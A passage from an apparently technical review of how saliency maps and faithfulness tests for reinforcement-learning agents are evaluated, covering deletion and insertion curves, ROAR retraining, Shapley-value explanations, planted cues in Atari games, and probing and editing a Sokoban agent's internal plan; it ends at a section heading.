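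The researchers also chose each method's settings by its score on the insertion test. They tried 4,918 combinations on ten states and kept the best one that took no more than three seconds per map. This is fairer than adjusting maps until they look reasonable, but the scores then describe methods tuned for this test. For occlusion, the tuning favoured squares one or two pixels wide, perhaps because the test restores individual pixels. Squares four pixels wide scored about average or worse. A good score for maps made with two-pixel squares is therefore weak evidence about maps made with the larger patches that researchers often use.

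### Unfamiliar images

Any image with many missing pixels is also an off-distribution input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this affects a network that classifies photographs. The network classified 76.68% of complete images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour. A new network trained on images with 90% of their pixels missing reached 63.53% accuracy.

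The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network could not use it. An output may collapse during a deletion test because important pixels are missing or because the image looks strange. Comparing the map with a random ranking helps, because deleting pixels in either order produces strange images, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Deleting one compact region, as a map might, makes an image strange in a different way from deleting scattered dots, as a random ranking does.

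### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove this confusion by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
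4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average the results of five separately trained networks.

A larger drop in accuracy counts as evidence of a better map, because the pixels it marked as important held information that the new network could not replace. The procedure requires a lot of computation. Comparing 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs required 540 altered datasets.

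The standard methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of an image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did worse than a single gradient map.

The main difficulty is that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds up, it is less safe to conclude that the original network did not depend on those pixels, because the retrained network may have learned to use others. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly treats ROAR more as a test of which features matter in a dataset than of which features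 a particular network uses.

ROAR can rate an input as unimportant even when the trained model depends on it. The brain-imaging decoder recovers *s* by subtracting a disturbance *d* from a channel containing *s + d*. Suppose two other channels contain only *d*, and the decoder subtracts half of each. Setting one of them to zero leaves half of the disturbance in the output, so the decoder depends on that channel. But a decoder retrained without that channel would subtract all of the other one and recover *s* perfectly, so ROAR would rate the missing channel as unimportant.

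A similar problem affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. Each example had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and a shared disturbance affected all 16. They removed the uninformative features first, following the order that the worst possible map would give. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell. With retraining, it held until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones. They concluded that testing without retraining makes a completely wrong ranking look good. But the best linear rule for such data also gives weight to uninformative features, because they help to cancel the disturbance. Accuracy probably fell early because the original model did use them.

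The Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested are a real example. Someone who looked only at the agents trained against an opponent that stands still would conclude that the opponent's movements don't matter. That conclusion is right about what playing Pong well requires, but wrong about the original agent, which lost badly without those movements.

Retraining has its own problems. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several later studies criticized the use of a fixed fill. If a map outlines a bird and the researcher deletes the outlined area, the new network may still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a variant called ROAD persistently favour blurry maps. In an experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), merely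 smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR results up to those of the best methods, which is consistent with this preference. A likely reason is that a network can guess a few scattered missing pixels from the similar pixels around them, but not a whole missing patch.

Retraining an agent would also change which screens it reaches, because it would make different moves, whereas a classifier receives the same photographs whatever it predicts. A difference in return could then come from what the new agent can see, how well its training happened to go, or the situations it gets into.

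### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Even without retraining, researchers can get different rankings of saliency methods by making small changes to the test. Tomsett and colleagues examined this with one network that classified small photographs into ten categories, four saliency methods and an edge detector. They borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, where it measures how well several judges agree. Each photograph acted as a judge that ranked the methods by how well they did on it. The statistic is

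α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

The agreement score is 1 if every photograph produces the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings are random. A low score means that the ranking on new photographs is largely unpredictable. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that measures of faithfulness can be unreliable for individual maps, so rankings of methods based on them may not be trustworthy. The results also depended on whether the researchers filled in removed pixels with the average colour or random colours, and different measures of faithfulness did not appear to measure the same property.

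A method can therefore be better on average without being better for a particular image. This matters because people usually look at the map of one frame. In the Atari benchmark, the occlusion method averaged 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man with a standard deviation of 3.2 between states, so the average is weak evidence about the map of any one state.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement among faithfulness measures is not due to measurement error. It breaks each measure down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. It rewrites eight existing measures in these terms and sorts them into three families.

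| Family | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict how much the output changes | Correlating the summed scores of removed features with the change in output |
| Dependence | Changing the highlighted features changes the output | Deletion curve |
| Retained support and invariance | The highlighted features alone support the output, or changing the others makes little difference | Insertion curve |

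Measures from different families can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Suppose an agent's preference for going left has a strength of 10. Two ghosts on the right contribute 6, whether the agent sees one or both, and a pellet on the left contributes 4.

| Order of the map | Output as features return | Average | Output as features disappear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet, ghost, ghost | 0, 4, 10, 10 | 6.0 | 10, 6, 6, 0 | 5.5 |
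| Ghost, pellet, ghost | 0, 6, 10, 10 | 6.5 | 10, 10, 6, 0 | 6.5 |

The map that ranks a ghost first does better on the insertion test, because one ghost supports the action more than the pellet does when nothing else is visible. The map that ranks the pellet first does better on the deletion test, because removing one ghost has no effect while the other remains. Both tests measure the agent correctly, but they use different meanings of "important". The insertion test measures whether a feature is enough to support the action, and the deletion test measures whether the action would weaken without it.

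According to Shanklin and colleagues, a saliency map doesn't specify whether removing the highlighted features would change the output or whether those features alone would reproduce it, so the test has to be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. Their case study concerns the reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. For an agent, deletion is the more relevant test for someone who worries that a sensor might fail, because they need to know what happens when one feature disappears. Insertion is more useful to someone looking for the smallest set of objects that would produce the same move.

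*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also notes that measures of faithfulness often conflict, but it proves that a certain kind of map would be optimal on ten of them at once, including deletion and insertion. The proof assumes that a map exists whose scores correlate as well as possible with the effects of removing features, for every collection of feature sets. No such map exists in the example with two ghosts. Removing the pellet alone has a larger effect than removing either ghost alone, so the pellet would need a higher score than each ghost. But removing both ghosts has a larger effect than removing one ghost and the pellet, so a ghost would need a higher score than the pellet. This conflict arises whenever one feature can substitute for another, which is common in games.

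Not every disagreement is about purpose, though. If a deletion curve falls because the agent has never seen a half-black screen, the test has failed for anyone who wants to know how the agent uses ordinary screens. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of fill is part of what faithfulness means or affects how accurately it is measured. In Atari games, it seems to be a bit of both, since black fill is a fairly clear test of how the agent responds to missing objects but also produces screens that the game would never show.

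### From one decision to a whole episode

Deletion and insertion curves measure how the agent's output changes on single frames. A researcher can instead mask a feature throughout a game and measure the return. This can give a very different result, and it is closer to what most people mean when they say an agent "needs" a feature.

Take again the Breakout agent for which moving left, staying put and moving right have Q-values of 12, 7 and 5, and which chooses them with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Suppose that masking the ball for one frame changes the probabilities to 30%, 10% and 60%. If the mask then disappears and the agent plays normally, the expected loss is

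Σₐ [π(a | s) − π(a | s′)] × Q(s, a),

where *s* is the original input and *s′* the masked one. This gives 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 points. If the three Q-values had been 12, 11.9 and 11.9, the same change in behaviour would have cost only 0.05 points. A large change in the action can therefore cost almost nothing. This is probably common in games such as Seaquest, where the best action is often barely better than the second best.

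When the mask stays on, the agent's altered moves lead to new states, where the mask alters its moves again. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, the total loss is the expected discounted sum of the single-step losses above, over the states that the *masked* agent reaches. These states may be very different from those in ordinary play. An agent that misses the ball early never reaches the screens on which a tunnel is open, so its return can't show how it would have used the tunnel.

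An agent can also compensate for a mask without learning anything new. If the mask makes it move the paddle left one frame late, the agent sees the paddle further from the ball in the next frame and may keep moving left for longer. A map of each frame could show a strong effect on the action even though the agent still catches every ball.

Conversely, small effects on single frames can accumulate. Suppose a mask raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per frame. The difference is barely measurable on any one frame, but over 1,000 frames it lowers the agent's chance of surviving from about 90% to 37%.

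If an agent has memory, the length of the mask also matters. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues hardly responded when they blurred the ball in the current frame, but its memory could still hold information about the ball from earlier frames. Masking the ball throughout the rally would test whether the agent can play without seeing it. However, a longer mask also keeps the agent in unfamiliar conditions for longer, so a fall in return may come from general disruption. Masking an equally large and conspicuous part of the screen elsewhere would give a basis for comparison. Editing the game's state instead avoids artificial-looking pixels.

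Measuring changes in both action and return shows more than measuring either alone. If masking a feature changes the action on many frames but not the return, the agent uses the feature, but either those choices matter little or the agent can correct its mistakes. If the return falls although few actions change, the next step is to look for rare frames where the feature is critical.

### Shapley values for behaviour, outcome and prediction

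Beechey and colleagues turned this distinction into a formal framework, which they first published in 2023 and extended in 2025. They calculate Shapley values for three different quantities:

- *Behaviour*: the probability that the agent takes a given action.
- *Outcome*: the return the agent actually obtains on average.
- *Prediction*: an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

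Each calculation needs a rule for what happens when only some features are known. Call the known features *C* and their current values s_C. For behaviour, the rule is the agent's average probability of taking action *a* over all the states it visits that share those values:

E[π(S, a) given that S_C = s_C].

For prediction, it is the average estimate of the return over the same states. For outcome, it is the return the agent obtains by choosing actions according to the averaged probabilities whenever it is in the state under study and playing normally everywhere else.

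Their self-driving car, which meets two road signs that each show an arrow and a distance, illustrates how the three can differ. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching its destination. At the first sign, either turn leads there equally fast. At the second, the wrong turn would take the car off the map. These are the Shapley values of the arrow, and in this example the distance has the same ones:

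| Explanation | First sign | Second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn the car takes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: return obtained | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the second sign, a car without access to either feature would turn at random. It would get 9 points half the time and −1 point the other half, for an average of 4. Access to either feature raises the average to 9, and the two features share the gain of 5. At the first sign, access to the features changes the turn but not the return. One prediction is positive and the other negative because the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second, so the information that the car is at the first sign lowers the estimate from its average of 8.5.

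In another example, an agent playing a small version of Mastermind has to find a secret code of two letters, each A or B. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue has a positive value for behaviour and for outcome because it helps the agent choose a good next guess. Its value for prediction is negative because two codes are still possible, and a different clue would have left only one. Someone who read the prediction map as an explanation of the agent's play might conclude that the clue made the agent play worse. Beechey and colleagues criticize earlier work for not clearly separating behaviour, outcome and prediction.

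Averaging behaviour or prediction values over a whole episode can't show which features matter in general. Beechey and colleagues prove that if each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it, every feature's average contribution is exactly zero, because each value measures a deviation from the agent's own average. In the example, the arrow's contributions to prediction, −0.25 and 0.25, cancel out. Outcome values need not cancel, though it is unclear how useful their average is.

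The calculation of outcome values hides a feature only in the state under study, which isolates the feature's importance in that state. The values therefore don't measure the effect of hiding the feature for an entire game. If an agent could cope with losing sight of the ball at any one moment but not for a whole rally, the ball's outcome values could be low in every state.

A more basic limit is that the rules for behaviour and prediction don't test causes. They use only the agent's responses to states it actually visits, without intervening on its input, so one could calculate these values from a recording of the states and the agent's action probabilities. That is why the distance on the road sign gets credit even if the car ignores it. Beechey and colleagues warn that their values don't reveal causal mechanisms, and recommend testing the hypotheses people form from them.

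Exact calculation is feasible only for small problems, because the number of possible feature sets doubles with each additional feature. The largest example in the 2025 framework paper, a game of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, has 65,536 possible sets of known squares. A problem with 30 features would have more than a billion sets.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to estimate Shapley values instead. One network receives a state with some features hidden and tries to predict the agent's action probabilities. Different states can look the same when features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the quantity the Shapley calculation needs. Another network learns to produce the Shapley values. A final correction spreads any remaining error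 equally over the features so that the values add up to the right total.

Outcomes are harder to explain because the agent plays differently depending on which features are hidden and in which state, so each combination has its own expected return. Beechey and Şimşek estimate these returns with a single value network that receives the current state, the state under study and the set of known features. Recordings of the original agent may contain few examples of the altered play, and collecting more requires running the altered agent. The approximation makes larger problems manageable, but even with perfect estimates, the distance on the road sign would still get its share of the credit.

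## Planted cues and comparisons across groups of agents

We know that the distance in the road-sign example should get no credit only because Beechey and colleagues invented the car and decided that it would ignore distances. With an ordinary Atari agent, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a surprising map may mean that the agent relies on something unexpected or that the map is wrong. Researchers can address this by planting a cue, which is a feature added to the game that indicates what to do for one group of agents but not for another. They then check whether the two groups' maps differ at that feature.

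Researchers can also use a planted cue to measure how often a map highlights a feature in agents that don't use it, which was missing from the inference about tunnels. Suppose a map highlights the cue in 18 of 20 agents that use it and in 2 of 20 that don't. The highlight has a Bayes factor of 9, so if a new agent had a 50% probability of using the cue, seeing the highlight would raise that probability to 90%.

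### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues used a pattern of pixels at the top of each frame to show a strong "expert" agent's most probable action. Only the position for that action was bright. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. They trained control agents the same way but made the pixels in the pattern random, so these agents had to rely on the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

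In all three games, the blur-based maps clearly highlighted the hint pixels for the "overfit" agents and objects in the game for the control agents. Random hints make a better control than no hints, because both groups saw bright pixels in the same place. An edge detector would have outlined those pixels for both groups, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned. However, the paper shows example frames and doesn't report how often the maps were right, so readers can't calculate a Bayes factor from it.

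Greydanus and colleagues describe the hint pixels as "regions that we already know to be important", but strictly they knew only that the hints were informative. The control agents' scores show that the rest of the screen also contained enough information to play well, so an agent could have used both. In some frames, the overfit agents' maps highlighted the ball as well as the hints.

The paper doesn't report testing the trained agents with the hints removed or changed. Computing the saliency map is a small test of this kind, since it involves blurring the hints for one frame and measuring the change in the network's output. But it doesn't show whether the agents could still play without hints. To find out, one could give the trained agents random hints and see whether the overfit agents' scores fall while the control agents' scores hold. A more specific test would set the hint to "left"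 when the ball is falling to the right. An agent that copies the hint would move left, whereas an agent merely disrupted by the odd display would make errors in no particular direction.

The overfit agents very probably did depend on the hints, which gave them most of the answer directly. The greater limitation is that the test was easy, because the cue never moved, nothing else was near it, and a single blur could remove it. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves. Greydanus and colleagues' claims about tunnels and aiming had no comparable check.

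Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program to provide a harder test with a known answer. The program matches a standard emulator exactly on 64 games, so researchers can compare an explanation of how the joystick changes the screen with how the console actually works. But the console is not a trained network, and its gradients are artificial substitutes because the original works in discrete steps, so a method that explains the console correctly might still fail on an agent.

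Pong agents that track the opponent's paddle rely on a cue that is harder for reviewers to catch. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that a standard agent failed even to catch the ball when the opponent was invisible but still playing. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) uses a similar agent to argue that maps can mislead outside reviewers. Viewers expect the opponent's paddle to matter, so a highlight on it doesn't raise suspicion the way a highlight on a row of stray dots does.

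### Thirty-one students

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether the maps helped people judge agents. They showed 31 students videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, then the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
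| Video with maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. (Greydanus wrote in a blog post that there were 30 students, but the percentages fit only 31.) Because the same students answered twice, the strength of this evidence depends on how many switched in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. A standard test gives p = 0.016 if seven students switched to the correct answer and none switched away from it, but p = 0.065 if nine switched to it and two switched away.

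All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the agents a second time. A comparison group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much.

The students also chose the visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% (21 students) chose the ball before they saw the maps, and the same share chose the hint pixels afterwards. At least three of the students who identified the hints still did not judge the control agent to be more robust. For the control agent, the share who chose the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, perhaps because its maps highlighted several objects at once.

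This task suited saliency maps because the answer was a visible spot on the screen. When Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal, which has no location on the screen, people shown saliency maps did no better than guessing.

### Memorized policies in Seaquest

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, used saliency maps to look for agents that earn high rewards by memorizing a policy. One of their Seaquest agents kept its submarine at a fixed depth and shot left or right at whatever appeared there. In a guided backpropagation map of the agent's advantage estimates, a fish at that depth stood out, while fish above and below were almost dark. They concluded that the agent had memorized its behaviour, and predicted that it could hardly react if a fish swam diagonally across the screen.

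They did not test this prediction, and the agent may ignore fish at other depths for another reason. If the submarine never leaves its depth and the fish swim horizontally, those fish can neither hit it nor be hit. The agent also responds to the fish that appear in front of it, which an agent replaying a fixed sequence of moves would not do. Sending in a diagonal fish would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that responds only to fish at its own depth should shoot the diagonal fish when it reaches that depth, while an agent that memorized its moves should fire at the same moments as before.

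A second agent showed the same pattern, but only in the map of its value estimate. The gradients of its policy output were too small to display, and the value map gives little evidence of how the agent chose its actions.

Guided backpropagation failed the original weight randomization check, but Rosynski and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't seem to apply to agents. Although they did not randomize weights, the contrast between the fish gives their argument some support, because an edge detector would outline similar fish equally strongly at any depth.

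Their best evidence that maps can be useful comes from a programming mistake. One network scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, so its score gave no sign of a fault, but the map of its value estimate was strong and chaotic. They could check the map against the code, and when they examined that part, they found a wrongly connected layer and an error in how the network combined its value and advantage estimates. This is a single success, and they don't say how often they checked the code after seeing a chaotic map and found no mistake.

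### Cues in other games and tasks

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a cue that nobody had planted. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the reward depends on how far right the character moves. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer, which change as the agent progresses. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains are fairly convincing.

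Both experiments involved training new agents, so they have the same limitation as ROAR. They show that the scoreboard contains enough information to master the training levels and that agents generalize better without it, but not how much the agent used to make the saliency map relied on the scoreboard. Freezing the timer while that agent plays would test this directly.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied the blur method to networks that predict the reward instead of choosing actions. In Breakout, the ball tended to be the most salient object. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes when the reward does, so the network can use it as a shortcut, and the paper recommends removing score displays from such tests. The maps predicted how sensitive the networks were to changes in the game, but not whether an agent trained on the predicted reward would behave correctly in the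 changed game.

A cue is more useful for testing if researchers can move it. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent has to pick up one of three coloured balls, and a red box stands next to the right ball, next to a wrong one, or nowhere. An agent that follows the box should go to the wrong ball when the box is next to it. Policies built from decision trees outperformed neural networks, and the paper argues that the networks had relied on misleading cues. But the decision trees also did better when there was no box, so the misleading cue cannot explain the whole difference.

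Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use tools such as a search engine. Some of their training prompts contained a tag. When at least 80% of the tagged examples were paired with search, the agents later searched unnecessarily on maths problems that had the tag. At 70% or below, this largely disappeared. A saliency map that doesn't highlight a weak cue may therefore be right.

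In a more demanding version of the hint-pixel experiment, researchers could train groups of agents with hints that are correct 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, then change the hints and measure how often each group follows them. Good saliency maps should highlight the hints more strongly in the groups that follow them more often.

It can also be difficult to give an agent a known defect. Before Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, they tried hiding other things. With half the screen hidden, the agent played only in the visible half, an obvious defect. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. With the enemies hidden, it never learned to play well. The agent that could not see its ship needed 160 million steps of training, compared with 50 million for the normal agent, so the two differed in training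 length as well as in what they could see.

### Salience added up over objects

Beylier and colleagues compare groups of agents whose training differs in a known way. They use the object profiles described earlier to track each agent's salience through training. For each of four Atari games, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, all using the same network design.

In Breakout, the early changes were similar for all four algorithms. Salience moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle before the agents' scores had improved noticeably. It later returned to the bricks in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which produced the difference from A2C and PPO described earlier.

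The final profiles differed clearly between algorithms in all four games. The separation scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 means that profiles differ no more between groups than within them and 1 means complete separation. The p-value was 0.01 each time, the lowest possible value with the 99 random reshufflings this test used.

These profiles include only objects that the researchers chose beforehand. For Breakout, they labelled the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the agent's score, but not gaps in the bricks, so the profiles cannot show whether a tunnel through them matters. Gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps for a custom version of Pong placed more than 60% of their salience on the background, which the profiles normally leave out.

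An object's size also affects its share of the salience. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their custom Pong, the ball's share was much higher even before training. Comparing agents on the same frames avoids most of this problem. The researchers took those frames only from A2C agents, but in Breakout the main differences between algorithms remained when they collected new frames for each analysis.

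### Recoloured bricks

To test whether the profiles predict anything about behaviour, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and calculated

Δr = (average reward with new colours − normal average reward) ÷ normal average reward,

using ten episodes in each condition. They repeated this for every agent after each million training steps. For the DQN and QR-DQN agents, whose losses came up earlier, the result approached −1, which is an almost total loss. The harmless control changes, to the score display and the wall above the bricks, altered a similar number of pixels.

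The DQN and QR-DQN agents clearly depended on the bricks' appearance, but the evidence that high salience predicts this kind of harm is weaker. The 40 agents used only four algorithms, and DQN and QR-DQN are closely related. If two of the four algorithms were vulnerable for reasons unrelated to salience, there would still be a one in six chance that they were the two with the most salience on the bricks.

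The algorithms also have different outputs. The remaining bricks largely indicate how many points are still available, so a map of Q-values may highlight them more than a map of a policy would, regardless of how fragile the agent is.

A further experiment avoids that problem by varying how DQN itself is trained. DQN and QR-DQN store past moments of play in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. Beylier and colleagues trained agents with buffers of 100 to 1 million moments, with three agents for each size. With larger buffers, salience on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and recolouring the bricks harmed DQN agents more. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Buffer size affects much else about what an agent learns, so it may influence salience and the harm from recolouring separately. Comparing the ten DQN agents with identical settings would help, by showing whether those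 with the most salience on the bricks also lost the most points.

Resistance to recoloured bricks doesn't mean that A2C and PPO produce robust agents in general. PPO agents also did badly in Blüml and colleagues' altered games, where the network's design mattered more than the learning algorithm.

The agreement that Beylier and colleagues found with three other saliency methods is not independent confirmation, because all the methods examine the same kinds of network with the same object labels. An error in the labels could therefore affect every result. SmoothGrad also differed from the other methods by giving the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents, possibly because it spreads salience from the ball and the score display onto them. Recolouring the bricks provides much stronger evidence than a fifth saliency method would.

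### A choice between two balls

Beylier and colleagues used the custom version of Pong to change the rewards while keeping the graphics almost the same. One version had a single ball, and the other two added a second. In one of these, the second ball didn't affect the score. In the other, the agent gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost a point each time it missed. After training, salience was highest on the first ball when the second didn't affect the score, and on the second ball when it did. Across 100 agents, the salience profiles of these two groups barely overlapped.

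The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents more often went for the ball with the higher salience. Agents trained with a worthless second ball sometimes went for it anyway, and it had some salience in their maps.

This is a useful positive control, because the researchers created the difference between the groups and the maps reflected it. But the rewards probably caused both the salience and the choices, so the experiment doesn't show that salience helps predict which ball each group prefers once the rewards are known. The agents' occasional choice of the worthless ball is more interesting, since the rewards alone would not have predicted it. One could test whether salience adds information by comparing agents with the same rewards and checking whether those with more salience on the worthless ball choose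 it more often.

The main text also says that swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. The appendix it cites reports salience for new agents trained with the colours swapped, but not those agents' choices.

### Moving buttons

In their last test, Beylier and colleagues used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agent has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour shown on a screen. It receives images of the scene and *proprioception*, information about the position and movement of its own arm. When the buttons never move, the agent can learn where to reach for each colour without looking at the buttons. Most of the salience was indeed on proprioception.

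The researchers trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, these agents had more salience on the buttons (a difference of 1.31 standard deviations, p = 0.009). The researchers took this as support for the idea that the original agents had overfitted to fixed positions.

For this test, the researchers almost certainly ran an unpaired t-test on two groups of ten agents, which was the right choice, but described it wrongly. The number of agents trained for each task is three in the text but ten in some figure captions. The test is also described as paired, although agents trained separately in two environments do not form natural pairs. An unpaired test with ten agents per group gives t = 1.31 × √5 = 2.93 and p = 0.009, exactly as reported. A paired test with ten pairs would give p ≈ 0.003, and an unpaired test with three agents per group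 would give p ≈ 0.18. Another reported statistic also implies 20 agents in total.

However, the result is fragile. When the comparison was repeated with gradient maps, the average difference went in the same direction, but the p-value was above 0.01 and the test was reported as inconclusive. The groups also differed greatly in skill, with average scores of 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons and −4.5 for those with moving buttons, so the extra salience on the buttons may partly reflect unfinished learning.

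Even a reliable difference in salience would not show that the original agents reach for remembered positions. A direct test would be to move a button after training and see whether an agent reaches for the button's old location, but the paper doesn't report one.

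## Testing the internal representation that a map suggests

An agent that reaches for a button's old location has learned something about that location, but the reach doesn't show what it has learned. The network may store a position and steer the arm towards it, or it may have linked each colour directly to a pattern of muscle activity. Editing the input can rule out some explanations, but two networks can respond identically to every edit tried so far and still work differently inside. To fully test a claim about the agent's strategy, researchers therefore have to find the proposed representation, change it, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

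In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for planning. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. A saliency map that highlighted a box and a distant target would fit both an agent that had planned a route between them and one that had only learned which push tends to work in such positions. Bush and colleagues decided against saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective, citing Atrey and colleagues.

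### Reading the plan

A *probe* is a decoder for a network's *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. The Sokoban network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never".
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never".

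Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended. For each class *k* (one of the four directions or "never"), the probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k. It multiplies them by the square's activations *g*, adds up the products, and picks the class with the highest score:

score for class k = w_k · g.

A probe with only 160 weights can hardly compute a route by itself. As a further check, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. However, the raw-board probes were at a disadvantage, because each receives only one square or a patch of nine, while the network has already brought in information from further away.

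The decoded classes, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately. But decoding these routes doesn't show that the agent uses them.

### Altering the plan

To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activations for a square:

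g′ = g + w_k.

They designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some, the agent could take either route to the boxes, and in others it could push one box to its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent started along it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

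Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. As a control, the researchers used vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates for five probes of each kind, with standard deviations in brackets.

| What the edit redirected | Layer | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) |
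| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| A box's route | 2 | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| A box's route | 3 | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

When the plan was altered in the third layer, the agent followed the new plan in about 198 of 200 levels for its own path and about 161 of 200 for the box.

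Some of the random vectors also worked well. For the agent's path in the third layer, their average success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Because a success rate can't fall below zero, at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than 60% of the levels. These levels offer only two routes, and a strong disturbance on the short one may be enough to send the agent along the other. Consistent with this explanation, leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The box result in the third layer, 80.6% against 4.1%, is therefore the most convincing.

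Disruption is an even less likely explanation when an edit makes the agent play better. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that the agent still needs to enter. Without extra time before its first move, the agent solved none of them. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or the one for pushing the box aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The results varied by layer. In the second layer, editing the planned step worked very well, but editing the planned push did no better than adding random vectors.

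The probes also showed new routes after the edits. The arrows on the edited squares are weak evidence, because adding w_k to *g* raises the score for class *k* by w_k · w_k regardless of what the rest of the network does. The arrows on unedited squares are more informative, and in the published examples they changed to fit the new route. Saliency maps can't be tested this way, because they show which squares matter but not what the agent is going to do there.

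### Directions that predict but do not steer

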